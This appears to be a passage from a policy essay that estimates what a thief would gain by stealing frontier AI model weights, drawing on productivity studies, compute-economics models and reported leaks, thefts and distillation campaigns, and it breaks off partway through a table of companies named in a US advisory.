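The researchers examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. One was what they call "implicit repository context", the developers' undocumented knowledge of their own code. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor and complained that it made changes in the wrong places. Another described a line that had to stay because an unusual case of backward compatibility depended on it. The model had no access to that reason, and the developer found it hard to explain. In Collins's terms, most of this is relational knowledge, since someone could have written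 a note beside the line.

The evidence for this cause consists of what developers said. Becker and colleagues did not compare developers whose model had the missing notes with developers whose model lacked them. They found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers more on jobs where they rated themselves as experts, but this could be because experts have less to gain from any assistant, even a well-informed one. The models were also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Occasionally a developer learned something about their own project from the model. One had not known that a function for writing tests existed until Cursor found it.

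### A repeat that developers did not want to join

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes why it went wrong. The table gives METR's estimates from both trials. Negative numbers mean that AI saved time.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
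| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because it meant doing half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they held back some jobs they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Others ran several agents at once, which made their hours hard to count.

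Some of this had affected the first trial too, as the participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* had also kept back important or daunting jobs. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimated how much the missing jobs and people might matter in the second trial. Under assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large effects, the estimated overall speed-up rose from 6% to about 20%.

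The ten returning developers still knew their projects far better than any model could, yet the estimated effect of AI on their work changed from losing time to saving it. Better models, better tools, more practice and better written instructions could all have contributed. The new recruits' projects included smaller and less mature ones, which should contain less unwritten history. If missing context were the main obstacle, AI should have helped the new recruits more than the returning developers, but their estimated saving was smaller. The intervals overlap too much for this result to refute the reply, but it doesn't support the reply either.

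METR has since piloted a study in which everyone does the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for further training a model. Those with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Such a task depends little on knowing one organisation's history, and a thief's engineers could expect similar gains on similar work. An earlier trial of 96 Google engineers, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), also used an assigned task. It found that engineers were about 21% faster with AI, though the estimate was imprecise.

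### How much businesses have to tell a model

Programmers already keep much of what a model needs in one place, the code. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 covers a wider range of work. Its researchers took a million records of businesses using Claude through the API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. They sorted the records by type of task and compared the average length of what customers sent with that of Claude's replies. Longer replies tended to go with more complex tasks.

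Across tasks, 1% more input went with 0.38% more output, or roughly

output length ∝ (input length)^0.38

On this pattern, a task with twice the output has about 6.2 times the input (2^(1/0.38)). Customers pay for every token they send, so they have a reason to leave out what the model does not need. Anthropic concludes that access to information might limit complex uses more than the model's ability does. Its example is a sales strategy for an important client. The customer database holds some of the information needed, but the rest is in the heads of account managers, marketers and people outside the company.

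These data cannot establish that missing context causes poor results, because they compare different kinds of task rather than the same task with more or less context. A request to reorganise a large program, for example, has a long input because the program is long. Anthropic also notes that some models do worse with very long inputs, which could produce part of the pattern. The records also leave out tasks that companies never tried because the necessary knowledge was in someone's head, and those cases matter most to the reply.

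The 2025 report did not measure success either. Anthropic (2026) added measures of success and complexity by asking Claude about the transcripts. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that success rates fell as the work became more complex. Either missing context or a model that was not good enough would produce that result.

Workers' own accounts are just as hard to interpret. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. People at startups reported larger gains. This could be because startups have less unwritten history that a model would lack, but they may also attract people who are keen on AI.

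The best test would give one model the same job inside its developer and at another company. The nearest evidence comes from two studies by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The first looked at 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of their working days yielded contributions that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Language models made those estimates, and Epoch AI treats them as an upper limit on the time saved. The second study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six leading models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The reply predicts this contrast, but the jobs and standards were so different that context may have little to do with it.

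### Writing know-how down for agents

Even if the reply is right about how important context is, thieves may still be able to steal it. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission that companies and governments are reorganising what they know so that AI can use it. Agents work better with more information, so their owners have a reason to record more than they used to. Some people already keep "memory palaces", programs that store every conversation word for word and sort the records into linked "rooms". Lohn thinks this makes more of an organisation's expertise available to anyone who can copy its files.

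Software teams may have gone furthest in writing down what they know. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes a group at OpenAI that spent five months building a product for which Codex wrote every line, including the documentation. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. A commentary with the same main title, *Harness Engineering*, puts the product at over a million lines and describes a knowledge base that the team kept in the code and continually improved. Agents could not see what people had agreed in a chat or kept in their heads, so the team had to put it into files.

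The estimate of the time saved comes from a company that sells Codex. The product also contained no old human-written code, so it lacked the accumulated history that caused problems for the developers in METR's study. But the project shows how much of its knowledge a team can write down when its agents depend on it.

The resulting files are small. At 40 bytes a line, a million lines take up 40 megabytes. A one-gigabit connection can move that in a third of a second, but takes over two hours to move a one-terabyte weight file. A limit on outgoing data that slowed the theft of weights would therefore do little to protect the written context.

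### Keeping a lithography machine running

Lohn's main example is extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on computer chips. The machines are hard to build even with stolen designs. According to Lohn, keeping them running takes decades of experience, which until now has been in the minds of teams of engineers.

Suppose a machine starts printing blurred patterns. An experienced engineer suspects one part, because similar readings came before a failure two years ago. In the past, the engineer might have replaced the part and mentioned it to a colleague. An agent that helps with the diagnosis needs the readings, the old service notes and the engineer's reasons for ruling out other parts, and it can save all this with the result of the repair. Anyone who copied the records of several hundred repairs would have much of what a new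 engineer learns from colleagues.

This example uses invented numbers to estimate how much the repair records could help a rival that already had the machine. If the machine runs for R hours between faults and the average repair takes D hours, it is running for R/(R + D) of the time. Let R be 168 hours, or one week. Suppose 95% of faults are familiar and take 8 hours to repair with the records or 80 without them. The other 5% are new, and take the owner's experienced team 40 hours and the rival's team 400.

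| Who runs the machine | Average repair, in hours | Share of time running |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 40 = 9.6 | 95% |
| Rival with the records | 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 400 = 27.6 | 86% |
| Rival without the records | 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 400 = 96 | 64% |

On these assumptions, the records close most of the gap. New faults account for 20 of the rival's 27.6 hours per repair, so experienced people still matter, mainly for rare problems. The rival also needs spare parts and technicians with hands-on practice, and the records will omit whatever the engineers noticed but didn't think to mention.

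Lohn's testimony is a plausible account of how incentives lead companies to record this knowledge, and the OpenAI project is one case where this has already happened. The testimony does not measure how much of the knowledge companies have recorded.

### How exposed is each kind of context?

Anyone who can read a company's files can make an exact copy of the context that people write down for agents, although a copy of the model's weights does not include it. An agent that works across several departments needs permission to read their files, so a single account may give access to files that the company used to keep separate. The company can still restrict access, and a copy loses value as the company's systems change.

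Further training can put context into the weights, so anyone who copies the weights also gets that context. Becker and colleagues suggest that training a model on a project's own code might have made it useful to the developers they studied. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI engineer who says the company trains its Codex models together with the Codex harness. Anyone can download that harness, so a thief could run a stolen Codex model with the tools it was trained to use.

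Stealing a model trained for a developer's internal work would reveal more of the developer's working knowledge than stealing a released one. Anthropic may have such a model. It has an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, against 54.8% for its earlier Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that Anthropic might be holding it back because it is highly specialised for internal tasks. This is a guess, and a model with better general abilities would also score higher.

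A rival can't copy context that exists only in people's heads, so it has to recruit those people. Lohn lists recruitment among the ways China acquires American technology. Each recruit brings only part of what the team knew. This kind of context is the least exposed, but it shrinks each time an AI agent records a meeting or an expert's correction.

### Whose context does a thief need?

For many purposes, a thief does not need the victim's context. Knowing why an odd line of code must stay in the victim's software is useless to a company with different code. That company's staff know their own systems, and a stolen model can use whatever they write down about those systems.

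However, the thief's own records may be disorganised. In the earlier example, a copied model that doubled the pace of the slow follower's researchers cut the lead at the next model from 13 months to 4. If disorganised records meant that the copied model multiplied their pace by only 1.3, k would be 3/1.3, or about 2.3, and the lead would be 1 + (2.3 − 1) × 6, or about 9 months. The follower could shorten the lead further by organising its records, without stealing anything else.

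The victim's context is worth most to a thief who wants to do the same work, such as running the same machine or training the next model by the same methods. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing employees, and the material that Anthropic cut from their assessment gives some idea of what this context includes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what they saw but could not describe in public, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding research back. Much of this was in a form that people could pass on. But METR says that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it. A thief would have to interpret the same figures without help from the people who produced them.

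## Calculations of what a copied model is worth without the leader's compute

Even a thief with well-kept records must run the copied model on its own chips, and researchers disagree about how much this reduces the model's value. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote RAND's report on protecting weights, argued in 2024 that a thief avoids the enormous cost of training and pays almost nothing to run the model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argued that theft becomes much less attractive if running the model becomes the largest cost.

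### What a thief saves and what it still pays

In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo described weights as the product of compute, training data and algorithmic insights, all of them expensive. A thief pays for none of these, nor for the talent and infrastructure that published training costs leave out. The thief still pays for inference, but Nevo called that cost "negligible".

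Both arguments fit a simple formula. Let F be the cost of producing the model, c the cost of running it on one task, and Q the number of tasks. The thief avoids F but still pays c × Q, so

share of total cost saved = F / (F + c × Q)

RAND gives figures of $78 million for training GPT-4 and half a cent per thousand tokens for running it. At that rate, a task that uses 10,000 tokens costs 5 cents. Someone who copies the model and runs a thousand tasks pays $50 instead of about $78 million. Running costs equal the training cost only after 1.56 billion tasks.

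Ord imagines that training compute levels off at about the amount used for GPT-5, which was OpenAI's leading model at the time, while developers improve performance by using 100 times as much inference. Each task in the example would then cost $5. A thief with 1.56 billion tasks would pay $7.8 billion to run the model. Stealing it would save only 1% of the total cost.

Ord makes an exception for people who need only a few answers, such as someone seeking information to help them obtain chemical or biological weapons. A thousand tasks would cost that person only $5,000. But they may not need to steal a model, because if extra inference can make up for less training, more models can reach the dangerous level, perhaps including some that anyone can download. Extra inference has limits, though, because performance often plateaus.

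The share of cost saved also doesn't fully measure what a theft is worth. Suppose no model on sale can do a task that is worth $50 to the thief. The thief gains $49.95 per task when inference costs 5 cents and $45 when it costs $5, so a hundredfold rise in running costs removes only about a tenth of the gain. The thief loses more from having a fixed number of chips, which can now do only a hundredth as many tasks.

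Ord also considers what happens if developers use the extra inference during training. A developer can let a model work on problems at length, train a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat the process. Google DeepMind used this method for AlphaGo Zero, its program for playing the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, and 3,055, the level of a professional player, when it did not. The weights therefore contained skill developed through inference during training, which a thief could use with little compute. But the rating formula implies that the version without search would win only about one game in 200,000 against the version with it. When Ord wrote, no laboratory had shown that repeating this process works for language models.

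### How developers divide their compute

Ord's argument carries more weight if developers already spend much of their compute on inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about equally between serving users and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024, a larger share had gone to R&D. Epoch AI has also broken down the spending of three other developers:

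| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | At most $2.9 billion |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $48 million |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai), January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $72 million |

The figures for MiniMax and Zhipu AI, both Chinese companies, come from their IPO documents. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its projections, so Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

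On these figures, inference took 40% of Anthropic's spending on compute, 21% of MiniMax's and 5% of Zhipu AI's. Inference was a substantial cost for Anthropic, which had many customers, but it did not dominate spending as it does in Ord's scenario. A thief with no customers can choose how much to spend on inference.

The 2026 figures show how fast total spending is growing but not how developers divide it. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent $5.6 billion of that in the second quarter, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), which cites the same filing.

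Inference has also become part of research, because AI agents now do some of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share that grew that much must have started at 1% or less, so it could still be small or could now be most of OpenAI's research compute. Either way, a thief who wants to use a stolen model for research has to divide the available chips between running the model and running experiments.

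### A tenth of the chips, a tenth of the copies

In this invented example, the leader has enough chips to run 1,000,000 copies of its model at once, and the thief has a tenth as many chips. The number of copies is the total capacity of the chips divided by the capacity that each copy needs:

| Inference needed for each task | Leader's copies | Thief's copies |
|---|---|---|
| Original amount | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
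| 100 times as much | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The leader has ten times as many copies in both rows. Ord points out that developers could instead keep the same number of copies and let each one work 100 times more slowly, which would produce the same total amount of work. A thief who serves the model inefficiently would run fewer copies. Outsiders without DeepSeek's serving methods needed about five times the hardware, and at that rate the thief could run only 200 copies instead of 1,000.

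Even a thousand copies, each working nonstop at the pace of a skilled person, would put in 168,000 hours a week, as much as 4,200 people working 40 hours each. That would be plenty for a weapons programme or a research laboratory, but far too little to serve a country's businesses.

### How much faster the thief's research could go

If the copies do AI research, their value also depends on the compute available for experiments. Another invented example uses a formula that economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

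research speed = compute^a × labour^(1 − a)

Labour is the research work that people and AI models do, and compute is what they have for experiments. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much research depends on compute. The leader's compute, labour and speed are all 1. The thief has 0.1 of the leader's compute. Before the theft it has 0.01 of the leader's labour, because its staff are few and its own models are weak. The stolen model raises its labour to 0.1, since it can run a tenth as many copies as the leader. With a = 0.5:

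before the theft: 0.1^0.5 × 0.01^0.5 ≈ 0.03

after the theft: 0.1^0.5 × 0.1^0.5 = 0.1

| Exponent a | Speed before | Speed after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (mostly labour) | 0.016 | 0.1 | 6.3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.1 | 3.2 times |
| 0.8 (mostly compute) | 0.063 | 0.1 | 1.6 times |

The theft helps most when research depends mainly on labour. But the thief has only a tenth as much of both inputs as the leader, so it ends up at a tenth of the leader's speed whatever the exponent.

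This formula assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of compute. The opposite assumption is that research needs the two in fixed proportions, with a certain amount of compute for each unit of labour:

research speed = the smaller of compute and labour

The speed of the thief in the example would then rise from 0.01 to 0.1, a tenfold gain, because most of its chips had been idle for lack of researchers. But suppose another follower has 0.1 of the leader's compute and 0.1 of its labour. Its speed is 0.1, and a stolen model that doubled its labour to 0.2 would leave its speed unchanged, because compute is already the bottleneck. A developer with many good researchers and few chips would be in this position.

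### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 when inputs must be used in fixed proportions and 1 in the Cobb-Douglas function. When σ is above 1, the inputs replace each other more easily than in the Cobb-Douglas case.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. A company that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee, so they estimated σ from

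ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the average wage and r the price of compute. The result was σ = 2.58, which means compute and labour can easily substitute for each other.

Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ, replacing raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models, because a realistic experiment needs more compute as models grow. Although the price of compute had fallen, the price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible under the theory, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labor and compute are needed in fixed proportions.

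Neither estimate is reliable. The data had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff counts did not separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments never changes in their data, which seriously weakens the second estimate because it is meant to show how companies trade such experiments against labour. The ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

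The disagreement matters for theft, and the following function shows how much:

speed = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

As σ approaches 0 or 1, it turns into the fixed-proportions formula or the Cobb-Douglas one with a = 0.5. Both followers below have a tenth of the leader's compute:

| σ | Follower short of labour (0.01 to 0.1) | Follower short of compute (0.1 to 0.2) |
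|---|---|---|
| 0 | Speed rises 10 times | No change |
| 1 | Speed rises 3.2 times | Speed rises 1.4 times |
| 2.58 | Speed rises 2.2 times | Speed rises 1.5 times |

If research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, stealing a model becomes more valuable to a follower short of labour and worthless to one short of compute. A compute bottleneck therefore protects a leader only against rivals who already have enough skilled researchers for their chips.

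Cunningham and colleagues call the findings on substitution between labour and compute inconclusive. They suggest developers could give different teams random amounts of each. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Their paper also suggests estimating the exponent a from spending. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, an extra dollar is equally useful whether it buys compute or labour, and compute's share of the budget equals a. Epoch AI's figures give about 0.75 for MiniMax, 0.72 for Zhipu AI and at least 0.59 for Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models, which gives 0.67. With a = 0.7, the theft in the Cobb-Douglas example would double the thief's research speed, from 0.05 to 0.1.

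This estimate of *a* could be too high or too low. The companies' staff costs include people who do no research, which lowers the estimate. But part of the R&D compute now runs AI agents, whose work counts as labour, and this raises it. The spending also reflects what these companies found worthwhile with their own mix of chips and people, which may be very different from a thief's.

Compute may also determine how useful new techniques are. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the estimated gains in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. If leading developers' recent insights work the same way, a thief with fewer chips will benefit less from them. Cunningham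 and colleagues offer another explanation, that developers found techniques suited to large models because they were building ever larger models. Researchers with less compute might look for and find different ones.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) calculates that halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of models' time horizons by about 45% if the number of researchers kept growing as before, and by 50% if that growth halved too. Extra researchers would thus make up for little of the lost compute. But the calculation assumes a particular relationship between compute, labour and progress, so it can't show whether that relationship is right.

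### The compute gap between developers

A tenth of the leader's compute is a realistic figure for some followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Scaling up the part-year figures in the spending table gives about $620 million for the two Chinese companies, compared with Anthropic's $6.8 billion, a ratio of 11 to 1. The comparison leaves out larger Chinese companies that also develop AI, such as Alibaba.

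Some followers do well with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, a comparable model, though the figure for o1 is largely a guess. Within seven months, a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, using roughly half the compute and knowing only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design.

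Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that efficiency can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Developers with more compute can test more ideas, and they learn from their rivals' publications. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China. Training on a leader's answers might shrink the gap severalfold, but probably wouldn't close it. Even a follower that learned a leader's methods on the day of a release would need perhaps three months for its own training run. Stealing the weights would let it skip that run, but it would still need to do a training run for the next model.

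Leading developers have added a lot of compute since then. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. At the end of 2025, its central estimates were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. OpenAI's total had quadrupled in a year, and the company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. These estimates do not cover Chinese developers, so they can't show whether the gap has widened.

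A thief with a tenth of Anthropic's total compute would have about 119,000 H100-equivalents. If the stolen model needed groups of 64 chips, the minimum Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3 efficiently, the thief could set up more than 1,800 groups, each handling many conversations at once, but would have no chips left for experiments.

A thief might be able to rent more compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five American developers used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. But the spare supply is shrinking as OpenAI and Anthropic expand, and the price of renting chips rose by about 30% from the start of 2026 to May. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed $542 billion to $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure, with some contracts lasting up to 20 years.

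Chinese developers also face American export controls on advanced chips, and China's own chip production is behind. They can still rent compute through cloud services or smuggle chips. Epoch AI thinks the gap in AI capabilities is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less certain about the longer term, when Chinese chip-makers may catch up.

A government could also pool the chips of several companies to run one stolen model. If five companies each had a tenth of the leader's compute, together they could run 500,000 copies in the earlier example, instead of the 100,000 that one company could run alone, but they would have to stop using those chips for their own models.

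## Case reports of leaks, thefts and distillation

All these calculations assume that someone has stolen a leading model, which may never have happened. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Press accounts from December 2026 still describe such a theft as a danger rather than something that has happened. The evidence on what a thief would gain therefore comes from related cases, including leaks of less closely guarded models, thefts of documents and data, and distillation, in which a lagging developer trains its own model on a leading model's answers.

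### Reading an empty record

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen a model. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer won't find anything missing. A developer that does discover a theft may keep quiet to protect its reputation, and an intelligence agency that finds out may classify the information. If a government runs a stolen model only on its own machines, outsiders have no chance to recognise it.

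In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. OpenAI told its staff that spring but did not tell the public, and the New York Times reported the breach in July 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, lists the incident among the industry's lapses.

Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that someone has stolen a leading model's weights. Let q be the probability that the public would know about such a theft by now. If there is no public case, the probability of a theft becomes

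p × (1 − q) / (1 − p × q)

Suppose p is 30%. The empty record lowers it to about 8% if the public would hear of four thefts in five, but only to about 26% if the public would hear of one in five. One in five seems more realistic for thefts by a state's intelligence service.

### How well developers guard their weights

The value of p depends partly on how hard the weights are to steal. RAND rates how well weights are protected on a five-level scale. A developer at level 3 should be able to stop criminal gangs, while levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop state-backed attackers.

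On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully reached level 3. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

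Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, since an outsider could easily miss a defence. But as Faisal describes it, Anthropic's own risk report from August treats sophisticated insiders, and governments that exploit previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards, and adds that no leading developer can yet stop them.

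Rosen's list of security improvements, in Mehta (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, includes cutting systems off from outside networks and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. Such measures could slow the development of models. They could also hinder the spread of tacit knowledge inside the company, because people learn much of it by watching their colleagues work. Kogut and Zander described the other side of this dilemma, that making knowledge easier to spread within a company also makes it easier for rivals to copy. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, nevertheless thinks that the developers could do much more and that the law should require it.

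RAND's scale is about model weights. Many more employees and suppliers need access to a developer's documents, code and training data than to its weights, and in most of the known cases this material was leaked or stolen.

### What has got out so far

In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models, which had 7 to 65 billion parameters, to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted the weights where anyone could download them. Meta had already published the code for running the models and a paper on their architecture, so the people who downloaded them had few of the problems that a thief with only the weights would face. At four bits per weight, the smallest model takes up just 3.5 gigabytes, and by mid-March hobbyists were running it on laptops. Today's largest models are hundreds of times bigger, so a similar leak would mainly help people who already had servers full of AI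 chips.

The other leak involved Mistral, a French developer. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model Mistral sold but had not published. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Mistral had built that model from Meta's Llama 2, so existing software could run it immediately.

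Both leaks came through people the developer had trusted with the files, and neither involved the best model of its day. The leaks support the earlier evidence that a copied model with a familiar architecture is quick to get running. They also show that a copy helps little with building the next model. Meta itself built LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, and most of the hobbyists who had adapted the original switched to it when Meta published it that July.

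Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took documents instead of a model. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the US Justice Department, he stole more than two thousand pages about the AI chips Google designs, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. He was founding an AI company in China at the time and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

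Like Klaus Fuchs, Ding had both the documents and the experience to understand them, since his job was to write software for those data centres. But the documents described how to build and run a large supply of compute, and nobody can copy the compute itself. The documents might have saved a well-funded chip designer some false starts. In its account, the Justice Department mentions pitches to investors but no working machine.

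In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming harness, Claude Code. The roughly half a million lines included features the company had not yet released. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the software. Competitors could study how Anthropic instructs its model, manages the model's memory and checks its use of tools. Engineers usually learn much of this know-how by trial and error. How much competitors gained is unclear. Kimi K3 performed about equally well in Claude Code and in Moonshot's own harness, so Moonshot, at least, had little to catch up on.

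Stolen training data may be worth more. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71* reports that hackers took private data from Mercor, a company that supplies OpenAI and Anthropic, and auctioned it. Mercor collects its data from large numbers of experts. The theft is an example of the Codifier's Curse, because the experts had turned some of their judgement into files for one set of customers and the hackers then offered those files to others. The Center for AI Safety thinks the data stolen in this and similar attacks could be worth billions of dollars. To get that much value from it, a buyer would need a strong model and the compute to train it.

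In another reported case, outsiders used a model without obtaining its weights. Attacksurfaceai describes how an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day of its limited release. The group was also using Anthropic's chips and software, so for a while it may have been better off than a thief who had only the weights. But a developer can cut off this kind of access once it finds out, whereas it cannot stop a thief from using stolen weights.

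| Case | What the taker got | What the taker still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's messages, 2023 | Private information about its technology | Weights, compute |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights, with the running code already public | The means to build a successor |
| Miqu, 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | The means to build a successor |
| Linwei Ding, convicted 2026 | Documents on chips and data centres | The chips and data centres |
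| Claude Code, 2026 | The code of a harness | The model it was built for |
| Mercor, 2026 | Training data from experts | A model to train, compute |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Temporary use of a model | The weights, lasting access |

No one in these cases got all of the weights, harness, data and internal documents of the same leading model. An intelligence service might collect them one at a time, and each would be more useful alongside the others. For example, someone with Mercor's data and a stolen model could continue training the model from where its developer stopped.

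### Learning from a rival's answers

A follower can also acquire some of a model's skill without touching its developer's files. In distillation, it sends the leader's model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The training works as it does with a human expert's judgements, except that the answer to question xᵢ is h(xᵢ), from the leader's model:

E(w) = Σᵢ error(g_w(xᵢ), h(xᵢ))

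As before, g_w(xᵢ) is the answer given by the model being trained. Because that model learns from examples, distillation can pass on tacit skill if the skill shows in the example answers.

Developers often use the method legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and they have more information to train on than outsiders do. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), trained the smaller model on the probabilities the larger one gave to every possible answer. Suppose a language model gives one token a 70% chance of coming next, another 20% and a third 10%. Its developer can train on all three numbers, but a customer usually sees only the token the model picked. Leading developers also hide much of the reasoning their models write before answering, so an outsider learns less from each question.

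The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of service. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. Fox News reports that Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within a day. A distiller can keep learning from a competitor's new models in this way, while a thief who copies the weights gets only one version.

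Answers are cheap compared with research. If each of MiniMax's exchanges produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, all 13 million would cost

13,000,000 × 2,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $390,000

Even if the real exchanges were ten times as long, the answers would cost under 3% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in the first nine months of 2025.

### Six named companies

The American government took up the issue in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns" by actors based mainly in China, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A more detailed accusation followed on 8 September, the date given in NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure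 Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory that named six companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* sets out the claims against each:

| Company | When | Models it allegedly distilled | What it allegedly took |
|---|---|---|---|
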